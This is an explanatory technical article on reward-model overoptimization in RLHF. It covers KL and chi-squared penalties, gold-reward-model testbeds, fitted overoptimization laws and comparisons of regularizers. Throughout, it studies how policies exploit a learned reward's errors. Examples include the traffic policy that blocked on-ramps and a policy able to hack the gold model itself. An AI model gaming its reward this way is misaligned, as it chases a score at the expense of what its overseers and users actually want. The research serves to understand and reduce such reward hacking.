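# Gold-reward-model experiments on overoptimization, and whether their findings hold in frontier-scale training

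## Background: learned rewards, drift penalties and overoptimization

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its output. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a second model learns from the comparisons to score responses, and further training pushes the language model toward responses that score highly. The score only approximates what people want, so if training pushes hard enough, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. The usual defence is one of several penalties on how far the language model drifts from its starting point.

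Human labels are expensive, so much of the evidence about these penalties comes from simulations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judges with a large, fixed "gold" reward model, and later experiments have done the same. Findings from such simulations may not hold for the largest language models, which train for longer and are scored by different judges.

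### From comparisons to a reward model

The textbook *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides standard RLHF into four stages. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example responses, collect preference comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model against that reward model. This literature calls the language model a *policy*, written π, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response y to a prompt x. The fine-tuned model from the first stage usually serves as the *reference policy*, π_ref. Policy optimization starts from this model, and drift means distance from it.

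The step from comparisons to scores rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a number r, its reward, and sets the probability that a judge prefers response 1 to response 2 at

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, point out where the formula could come from: it holds exactly if a judge perceives each reward with some random noise of a particular shape (a Gumbel distribution) and picks whichever looks higher.

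To fit a reward model, developers minimize −log σ(r_w − r_l) over all labelled pairs, where r_w is the reward of the preferred response and r_l that of the other. (Logarithms are natural throughout.) A pair that the model orders correctly by a margin of 3 adds 0.05 to the loss, and a pair that it orders incorrectly by the same margin adds 3.05. Only differences in reward enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. The data constrain the model only on the kinds of response that people compared, so its scores for text unlike anything in the dataset are extrapolations.

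### Optimizing a policy against the reward

The standard objective trades expected reward against drift:

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π || π_ref), with KL(π || π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))],

where both averages run over responses that the policy itself produces. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form:

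π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Substituting this formula into the objective turns it, for each prompt, into β log Z(x) − β · KL(π || π_opt). A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when its two distributions agree, so the maximum lies at π = π_opt.

The exponential turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability. With β = 0.1, if the reference policy produces two responses equally often and one scores 0.5 higher, the optimal policy produces the higher-scoring response about 148 times as often as the other. Halving β raises this factor to about 22,000. The factor is the same whether the 0.5 lead reflects better text or a mistake by the reward model.

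Practical methods approximate this optimum in different ways. *Best-of-n* draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one that scores highest on the learned reward model, usually called the proxy, without changing the policy's weights. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 draws and only 5.9 for a thousand.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced *proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for games and simulated robots. In RLHF, the current policy writes a batch of responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes several passes of updates over the batch before sampling again. A clipping rule removes any incentive to change the probability of an action by more than a set fraction, say 20%, relative to the policy that wrote the batch.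 This rule controls how fast the policy drifts, and the KL penalty controls its total distance from the reference policy, although Gao and colleagues note that clipping also slows the growth of that distance.

*Offline DPO* does without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) solves the closed form above for the reward, which gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z, and puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. Z cancels because it is the same for both responses, and what remains is a loss that updates the policy directly on a fixed file of labelled pairs:

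−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]).

*Online DPO* keeps this loss but replaces the fixed preference data with comparisons collected during training. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the current policy writes two new responses at every step and another language model picks the better one. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) observes that many variants are only partly online, since they collect data in batches and may mix in old responses.

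"Online" therefore covers both fresh samples and fresh labels, which are easy to confuse. PPO against a frozen reward model uses fresh samples, but the reward model that scores them was trained on old comparisons. Guo and colleagues stress that such a reward model must still score text that was not in its training data.

### What each divergence charges

Reverse KL, the penalty in the objective above, belongs to a family called *f-divergences*. The ratio u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. An f-divergence is the average of f(u) over responses from the reference policy, for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the common choices, four of which are relevant here.

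If the reference policy gives a response once in 100,000 tries, a tenfold rise in its probability takes it to once in 10,000, and a thousandfold rise to once in 100. The middle columns below give the penalty each time the policy produces the response, f(u)/u, before multiplication by β. The last two columns show how far the response's reward must exceed that of a response with unchanged probability for the optimal policy to raise its probability by that much. They follow from a result in both Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues that, at the optimum, reward equals β times the derivative f′(u), plus a constant.

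| Divergence | f(u) | Charge, tenfold | Charge, thousandfold | Reward lead, tenfold | Reward lead, thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | 2.3 | 6.9 | 2.3β | 6.9β |
| Forward KL | −log u | −0.23 | −0.007 | 0.90β | 0.999β |
| Jensen-Shannon (twice the usual definition) | u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2) | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.60β | 0.69β |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 8.1 | 998 | 18β | 1,998β |

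Raising an output's probability from ten times to a thousand times its original value triples the penalty under reverse KL but multiplies it by more than a hundred under chi-squared. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) explain that the KL penalty grows linearly in log u, where u is the ratio of the new probability to the original, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially in log u.

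The entries for forward KL are negative because this divergence penalises the responses that *lost* probability. As a response's probability falls toward zero, −log u grows without limit, so the policy has to keep producing everything that the reference policy produces. Reverse KL doesn't require this, so a policy can settle on a few responses. Wang and colleagues tried the alternatives to get more diverse output. Forward KL and Jensen-Shannon do little to hold back a response that the reward model overrates, because once its reward lead nears β or 0.69β respectively, almost nothing limits the rise in its probability.

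Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that KL is too weak to prevent overoptimization because, unlike chi-squared divergence, it does not measure how well the accuracy of a reward model fitted on the reference policy's responses carries over to another policy. They use a mixture of chi-squared and KL, because pure chi-squared can push probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the substitution that DPO relies on. With rewards between 0 and R, the optimal policy under the mixture can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under KL alone. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are roughly 11 and 22,000, constant factors aside.

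### Overoptimization, and three claims about it

Overoptimization means that further gains in proxy reward come with a fall in what the proxy stood for, whether human approval or the score of a gold reward model. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives roughly as people do. But a policy that maximized average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving fast while the cars on the ramps never reached their destinations.

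Overoptimization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same kind, so a held-out test can reveal the problem. A reward model can do well on a held-out test and still fail during optimization, because optimization changes which responses it has to score. Huang and colleagues call the problem "causal or counterfactual" for this reason. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking more strictly than overoptimization. Under their definition, it occurs only when the true reward ends up below that of the policy from which training started. A run whose true reward rises and then loses half its gains has overoptimized but does not meet that definition.

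Three claims from the simulations might carry over to other training, but evidence for one does little to support the others. The weakest claim is only that overoptimization occurs. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert calls it unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned model, and it would be surprising if large-scale training were exempt.

Gao and colleagues also made the stronger claim that gold reward fits d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL drift and a and b are constants fitted to each setting. Both curves rise, peak and fall. If these formulas held elsewhere, a developer could estimate the peak from the early part of a run.

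Other findings rank regularizers, the penalties and other rules that limit drift. One example is that chi-squared beats reverse KL. Whether such rankings transfer is the main question, because a developer would use them to choose a penalty. They are also the easiest of these findings to overturn. Chi-squared does better when the proxy's worst errors are on responses that the reference policy almost never gives. A reward model that merely overrates long answers errs on responses that are already common, so chi-squared's harsher penalty for making a response a thousand times more likely may not help. The curve could keep its shape in both cases even if the ranking of the penalties reversed.

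### Why strength comes before rank

A ranking of regularizers means little unless the strength of each has been tuned, because equal values of β don't make penalties equally strict. Huang and colleagues define chi-squared with a factor of one half that Wu and colleagues leave out, so the same β is twice as strict in Wu and colleagues' paper. If, under Wu and colleagues' definition, the chi-squared coefficient is about 0.13 times the KL coefficient, both penalties require the same reward lead for a response's probability to rise tenfold. For a twofold rise, chi-squared requires little more than a third of the lead that KL does, but for a thousandfold rise it requires 37 times as much. An experimenter who compares the two at a single pair of settings could therefore get either order.

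In the original PPO experiments, changing the clipping limit was enough to change which method ranked first. On seven simulated robotics tasks, clipping came first with a normalized score of 0.82 at a 20% limit. At a 30% limit it scored 0.70, below the best adaptive KL penalty (0.74) and the best fixed one (0.72). Language model training can be even more sensitive to such settings. Practitioners commonly run DPO with β around 0.1, but *GAW-PO* (2026) found that standard DPO did best near 0.02 and deteriorated sharply at 0.01 and below. A rival method would therefore look much better against DPO at 0.005 than at 0.02. *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024) suggests that earlier work underestimated the importance of tuning and so reported baselines below their best.

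The remedy is to sweep the strength of every method. Laidlaw and colleagues did this and compared each regularizer at its best coefficient. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) swept the settings of its KL baseline to rule out poor tuning, and its own method, DRPO, stayed ahead throughout. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) swept β for each method and plotted reward against KL drift. In a gold-model experiment, the upper edge of such a plot is the KL-reward frontier, the highest gold reward at each amount of drift. The reverse-KL optimum has, by construction, the highest *proxy* reward attainable at its level of KL, so another divergence can beat it at equal drift only on gold reward, by directing the same drift toward better responses.

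An experimenter with a gold model can see which coefficient in a full sweep was best, but a developer with only a proxy cannot. Huang and colleagues concede that it is unclear how to choose their ideal β from data. A penalty that works tolerably over a wide range of strengths may therefore be more useful than one that performs better at its best setting but works well only over a narrow range. Gao and colleagues, who found that a KL penalty did not measurably improve the frontier, warned that this result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters".

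## How the gold-reward-model testbed works

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges because measuring overoptimization takes so many judgments that collecting them from people would be too expensive. Two policies from neighbouring points on a training curve may differ by only a percentage point or two in how often people prefer them, and even 2,500 comparisons leave a standard error of one point on a win rate. Fitting a curve takes many such measurements, and the fit has to be repeated for each proxy and each dataset. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the testbed with open models and scored 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Generating and scoring these 12.5 million responses took about 700 GPU-hours.

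The testbed measures how far a policy can exploit the difference between a proxy and the gold model. Its main limitation, according to Gao and colleagues, is that it does not capture any difference between the gold model and what people want.

### The judge, the labels and the proxies

The gold model came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained GPT-3 models to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the reward models were trained on the resulting pairs. The project's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, but its reward models had only 6 billion, because the smaller size saved computation and reward-model training at the larger size could be unstable. In a cross-validation test, such reward models predicted the choices of labelers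 who had supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of pairs, so these models predict a labeler's choice roughly as well as a second labeler would.

A 1.2B policy from the GPT-3 family, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, writes two responses to the same prompt. The fixed gold model scores both, and the higher-scoring response is labeled as preferred. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 comparisons this way and kept 10% for testing. They trained proxies of 3M to 3B parameters on the other 90,000, each a GPT-3-style model that outputs a single number instead of text. They dropped two even smaller proxies that barely beat chance. They then optimized the policy against one proxy at a time, while the gold model scored the results without influencing the optimization.

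These labels are less noisy than human ones. The testbed always labels the response with the higher gold score as preferred, however small the difference, whereas a Bradley-Terry judge often picks the worse of two nearly equal responses. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing labels at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and got noisier results.

Because deterministic labels present every preference as certain, a proxy trained on them learns to separate responses by margins that are too large. To correct for this, the experimenters multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen so that the probabilities computed from the scores matched the gold model's as closely as possible on a validation set. They also shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 therefore means one standard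 deviation above the starting policy's average.

This recalibration came after the experiments and would have changed little in them. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the proxy's scores. In PPO without a KL penalty, multiplying the reward by a constant multiplies the gradient by the same constant, which the Adam optimizer cancels. With a KL penalty, the scale matters because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty coefficient β. The best β in one testbed is therefore a poor guide to the best β in another unless their proxies score on the same scale.

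### Optimizing the policy and measuring its drift

Gao and colleagues drew one large pool of N responses per prompt and reused it for every value of n, because drawing fresh responses each time would waste most of them. They sorted the pool by proxy score. If n responses are picked from it at random, the one ranked i-th from the bottom of the pool has the highest proxy score of the n with probability C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. Averaging the gold scores with these weights gives an unbiased estimate of the expected best-of-n gold score for every n up to N.

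The experiments used the usual formula for the KL of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) later proved that this formula is only an upper bound. If the reference policy gives two answers equally often, the true KL cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, which is a fair assumption for long answers but not for one-word answers.

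"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used PPO with mostly default settings for reinforcement learning. The KL penalty was zero except in one group of runs that varied it. In that group, the penalty acted like early stopping. With no penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root grew roughly linearly.

### The two fitted laws

With R for gold reward and d = √KL as before, the two laws are:

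best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

Here a controls how fast gold reward rises at first, and b controls how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b), with a gold reward of a²/(4b), and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve has derivative a − b − b·log d, so it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b·d.

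With a = 1 and b = 0.4 in the reinforcement-learning law, values chosen only for illustration, the gold reward peaks at d = exp(1.5) = 4.48, which is a KL of about 20. The reward there is 0.4 × 4.48 = 1.79. At d = 2, a KL of only 4, the reward is 1.45, or about four-fifths of the maximum. Past the peak, it falls to 1.35 at a KL of 64 and returns to its starting value of zero at a KL of about 148.

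The peak's position is very sensitive to b. If b were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the peak would move to a KL of 106, with a gold reward of 3.1. Yet at a KL of 4 the two curves differ by only 0.14, so someone who fitted the law to the early part of a run could easily mistake one for the other and misplace the peak by a factor of five.

Using the square root of KL has a theoretical basis. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proves that no policy can gain more than σ√(2·KL) in reward if the reward's distribution under the reference policy has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. This bound is fairly tight. With a perfect proxy and normally distributed rewards, the best of 1,000 draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, and the bound allows 3.44. Mroueh also shows that the guarantee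 for gold reward weakens as the proxy overestimates. The terms that the two laws subtract, b·d² and b·d·log d, however, came from trying curves on the data.

The reinforcement-learning formula is flawed because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which fixes the slope but extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried a power law with an extra free parameter, but the fitted curve was close to the logarithm. They kept log d and noted that the formula probably fails near the start of training.

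The experimenters chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6, and it then predicted the results well when they ran the experiment out to n = 60,000, a KL of about 10. This was a shorter extrapolation than the number of draws suggests, because sixty times as many draws raised d only from 2.4 to 3.2. The reinforcement-learning law had a weaker test. Its coefficients, fitted to the low-KL part of the curves, extrapolated well to the rest, but the experimenters had not settled on the formula before seeing the later data. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores, which are the only scores a developer without a gold model can see.

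Both laws describe averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less orderly. One prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, the top answer was about tornadoes. Its proxy score was 0.90, compared with 0.23 for the sponge, but its gold score was −0.34. With 30,000 draws, the top answer described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Few people would consider it a better answer than the sponge, but the testbed defines the gold model's scores as correct.

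### Proxy size and preference data

With the policy and the 90,000 comparisons held fixed, larger proxies led to higher gold rewards. In the best-of-n law, both coefficients changed smoothly with proxy size. In the reinforcement-learning law, one value of *a* fit all sizes and only *b* fell, roughly logarithmically with parameter count. Under that law, a larger proxy hardly changes the early part of a run, but gold reward peaks much later.

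Gao and colleagues suggest that the two coefficients reflect different kinds of error. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the gold reward's variance. Responses that the proxy scores 4 points above average are then, on average, 3 points above average in gold reward, and those it scores 8 points above are 6 points above. This kind of noise makes the policy gain less gold reward than the proxy score indicates, an effect that Gao and colleagues link to a, but it can never make gold reward fall.

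"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in gold reward to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data, and links this effect to b. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. Under this interpretation, larger proxies have a smaller b because they generalize better to unfamiliar text.

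More preference data also raised gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though the coefficients followed no simple formula. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and repeating the same data didn't help. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, compared with 0.693 for random guessing, while a single pass over 8,000 gave 0.655. Larger proxies improved faster beyond the 2,000-comparison threshold but didn't need substantially less data to reach it. Gao and colleagues say this last result contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be specific to their setup.

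They also found weak evidence that proxies with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss. This would be convenient, since validation loss is easy to measure, but it did not hold among the five proxies that Coste and colleagues trained on identical data with different random seeds. The one with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimization, while some with lower losses did.

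### Why KL cannot compare optimization methods

PPO needed far more KL than best-of-n both to achieve a given gain in gold reward and to overoptimize. Best-of-n selects among responses sampled from the reference policy, so it can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was under that policy. Each PPO update starts from the policy the last one produced, so the drift accumulates. To reach a KL of 20, where the curve in the example above peaks, best-of-n would need about 1.3 billion samples per prompt.

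KL also counts changes unrelated to reward. A policy that came to prefer "large" to "big" would drift from the reference policy without getting better or worse. A small, targeted change can substantially alter behaviour while adding little KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL gives clean trends within one method but should not be used to compare how much optimization two methods have done. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike. PPO started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward than best-of-n, then reached a higher peak in gold reward.

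The same caution applies, less strongly, to comparisons of regularizers. Two penalties in the same PPO set-up have more in common than PPO and best-of-n do, but they still distribute drift differently. In Mroueh's bounds for best-of-n, going from 100 to 1,000 draws raises the bound on KL from 3.6 to 5.9 and the bound on chi-squared divergence from 49 to 499. Two policies matched on KL may therefore be far apart on chi-squared, so it helps to report the best gold reward that each penalty reaches at any amount of drift, alongside the KL-reward frontier.

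### How much optimization a dataset can support

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes the missing law for preference data, under which the attainable gain in gold reward grows as √min(log M, K). Here M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget.

In this model, the gold reward of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws lies about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. A KL budget of K allows a choice among roughly e^K responses, which limits the gain to σ√(2K). The data also limit the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about the rest. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The lower of the two limits applies, so once K passes roughly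 log(pM), the comparisons contain too little information to make further drift worthwhile.

Aouad and colleagues also prove that, for large K and M, a policy can achieve a gain within a factor of √2 of the upper bound. This gain comes from a dataset that compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which yields a complete ranking of them.

The theory sets a ceiling on gold reward but doesn't explain why the reward falls. The proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate of gold reward given the data, and optimizing a policy harder against such an estimate doesn't lower gold reward on average. Real proxies are worse estimates, so the downturn in Gao and colleagues' curves must come from errors that the ideal proxy doesn't have.

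The experiments test how the gain depends on M. The judge was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, an open 70B reward model. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4B chat model, wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. Pairing the responses gave 300 comparisons per prompt, or 300,000 in total. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on sets ranging from 600 comparisons to all 300,000. They evaluated the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

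Across ten dataset sizes, a line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in this peak for the 0.6B proxy, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. With deterministic labels, the √(log M) line explained between 97.0% and 99.2% of the variance for every proxy size. Data therefore has steeply diminishing returns. When M grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) rises only from 2.53 to 3.55.

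The evidence for the square root itself is weaker, because log M and √(log M) have nearly the same shape over this range. For the 0.6B proxy, a line in log M explained 99.0% of the variance, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from the square-root fit. For the two larger proxies, the square-root form was a significantly better fit.

In a further check, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so that 33.6% of them differed from the deterministic ones. The fits for the 0.6B and 1.7B proxies dropped to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and log M now fit marginally better than the square root of log M for the 0.6B proxy. They suspect that noisy labels need more data before the predicted pattern emerges. Growth remained slow and roughly logarithmic in every setting.

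The amount of training grew with the amount of data, which may confound the results. Each proxy saw its data once, in batches of 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest 500. The earlier finding that extra passes over 2,000 comparisons bring almost no improvement suggests that data matters more than the number of updates, but it came from different models and a dataset near the bottom of the size range.

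More importantly, Aouad and colleagues never trained a policy. They simulated one by either picking the response with the highest proxy score or reweighting all 8,192 stored responses by the exponential of their proxy scores. The reweighting applies the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalized objective to a fixed pool. Either way, the simulated policy can only repeat text that the reference policy has already generated. Even with all its weight on a single response, its KL is only log 8,192, or about 9. Some of Coste and colleagues' PPO runs reached KL values above 150, although their estimate of KL is accurate only for small changes in probability.

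A trained policy can also learn to write responses that would never appear in 8,192 draws, and a proxy's errors are likely to be worst on those responses. The law therefore describes how much preference data can support *selection* from a fixed policy's output. Aouad and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether the law also holds for PPO or with human preferences.

### Settings in later experiments

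Most later work has kept Gao and colleagues' design but adapted it to open models and smaller budgets. Coste and colleagues took their 7B gold reward model from AlpacaFarm, a public simulator of human feedback, and trained proxy reward models of 7M to 1.3B parameters and a 1.4B policy. Because human annotators often disagree on a quarter or more of comparisons, they ran the experiments both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped. They reproduced the overall pattern of the original results, but in best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, they found overoptimization difficult to observe without the added noise. A testbed with clean labels and mild optimization may therefore produce little overoptimization for a regularizer to prevent.

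Two experiments from 2024 used larger proxies. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* trained 2B and 7B proxies on 20,000 gold-labelled comparisons and optimized a 2B policy against them. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* used 13B gold reward models with 7B proxies and policies, and sampled its labels from Bradley-Terry probabilities. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a smaller 410M policy with 70M and 160M proxies so that it could run four rounds of relabelling and, in most settings, eight random seeds.

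The testbed is hard to scale up because the judge has to be more capable than the proxy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used an 8B judge for policies of 1B and 1.5B, each paired with a proxy of its own size. For policies and proxies of about 3B, it switched to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano to keep the judge more capable than the proxy. A laboratory that wanted to test its largest reward model as a proxy would have no stronger model to act as judge.

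Two other recent papers change the judge. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) averages two judges' scores, which correlate at 0.925, and trains its proxies on 5,000, 20,000 or 80,000 comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) uses a 32B judge that picks the better of two stories instead of scoring each. It trains policies by online DPO, using proxies that also pick the better story.

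The table compares the original design with later practice. Its step counts aren't directly comparable because batch sizes differ. For example, one step in Raychev and colleagues covers 192 prompts.

| Part | Original design (2022) | Usual setting since | Departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 6B reward model trained on human rankings | Public reward model of 7B or 8B | 70B in Aouad and colleagues; 32B, giving verdicts, in Raychev and colleagues |
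| Labels | 90,000 training comparisons; the higher gold score always wins | 20,000 to 80,000, by the same rule, sometimes with 25% flipped | 600 to 300,000 in Aouad and colleagues, with Bradley-Terry sampling as a check |
| Proxy | 3M to 3B | 7M to 7B | Up to 14B in Raychev and colleagues |
| Policy | 1.2B, with some runs at 6B | 0.4B to 3B | Up to 8B in Raychev and colleagues; none trained in Aouad and colleagues |
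| Optimizer | Best-of-n; PPO, mostly without a KL penalty | Best-of-n; PPO, often with a small KL penalty | Online DPO in Raychev and colleagues; reweighted samples in Aouad and colleagues |
| Run length | Up to 60,000 draws; PPO past the gold peak | Up to 12,500 draws; 3,000 to 6,000 PPO steps | Four rounds of 6,000 PPO steps in Wolf and colleagues; about 460 online DPO steps in Raychev and colleagues |

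## Which regularizers did best in the testbed, and by how much

In Laidlaw and colleagues' gold-model experiment, the best chi-squared penalty beat the best KL penalty by 0.13 points of gold reward, while training with no penalty lowered gold reward by about 7 points. The choice between the two penalties therefore made little difference in that experiment once both were tuned. They differed more in how wide a range of coefficients worked, which matters to a developer who has no gold model to tune with.

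### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained a 1.2B policy against a 1.2B proxy with several strengths of KL penalty. At any given KL, the runs with a penalty had higher proxy reward than the run without one, but the gold reward was the same. A stronger penalty only made a run settle at a lower KL, so stopping the run without a penalty at that KL would have given the same result. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and gold reward without raising the gold reward at a given KL, Gao and colleagues switched it off in all their other experiments.

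They tested this at only one pair of model sizes, and their warning about hyperparameters applies to the result. They also could not explain why PPO's clipping rule, which slows drift from the reference policy only indirectly, seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty.

If a KL penalty works like early stopping, comparing runs only at the end of a fixed training length can exaggerate its benefit. An unpenalized run that has passed its peak will score much worse than a penalized run, even if its best checkpoint was just as good. The penalty is still useful in practice, because people without a gold model don't know when to stop training.

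### Chi-squared against KL

Laidlaw and colleagues used PPO to train a 1.4B policy against a 70M proxy reward model, with an 8B model as the gold reward model. They say they fine-tuned the proxy on AlpacaFarm's preference data, and they don't mention using labels from the gold model. The gap between proxy and gold reward may therefore include differences between two sets of preferences as well as the small model's mistakes. They tried nine coefficients for each penalty, with five seeds per coefficient. The table gives the median gold reward and the standard deviation across seeds. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty ended at 9.16 ± 0.80.

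| Coefficient | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 ± 0.68 | 8.80 ± 2.24 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 ± 3.27 | 9.48 ± 1.02 |
| 0.0008 | **16.94 ± 0.07** | 8.84 ± 0.42 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 ± 0.08 | 14.22 ± 2.81 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 ± 0.11 | 12.73 ± 2.75 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 ± 0.11 | **16.81 ± 0.27** |
| 0.08 | 16.43 ± 0.07 | 16.52 ± 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 ± 0.10 | 16.33 ± 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 ± 0.10 | 16.25 ± 0.13 |

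With each regularizer at its best coefficient, chi-squared gained 0.57 over the reference policy and KL gained 0.44. Chi-squared's gain was almost a third larger, but the difference of 0.13 is only half the standard deviation among the KL runs. There is stronger evidence that chi-squared works over a wider range of coefficients. It beat the reference policy at five of the nine coefficients, and those five span a factor of 100. KL did so at two, which differ by a factor of about three.

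However, chi-squared tolerated only coefficients that were too strong in this experiment. Both penalties fail abruptly one step below their best setting, where chi-squared falls to 14.05 and KL to 12.73. A developer who followed the table would start with a high coefficient and accept a smaller gain.

In the same experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini judge the trained policies against the reference policy. The median win rate was 52.83% for chi-squared and 51.50% for KL. The five chi-squared runs ranged from 51.98% to 53.98%, and the KL runs ranged from 11.93%, in a run that had clearly collapsed, to 53.75%.

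That collapse barely showed in the gold reward. With a standard deviation of 0.27 across five seeds, no two KL runs can differ by more than about 0.85 in gold reward. So if both measurements describe the same five runs, the collapsed run still scored about 16 or better with the 8B gold model, far above the 9.16 from training with no penalty, yet lost 88% of its comparisons when GPT-4o-mini judged them. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that a policy could hack the gold model. For that reason they did not train a language model directly on it as an upper limit, as they had done with the true reward in their other environments. A difference of 0.13 in gold reward is therefore hard to interpret.

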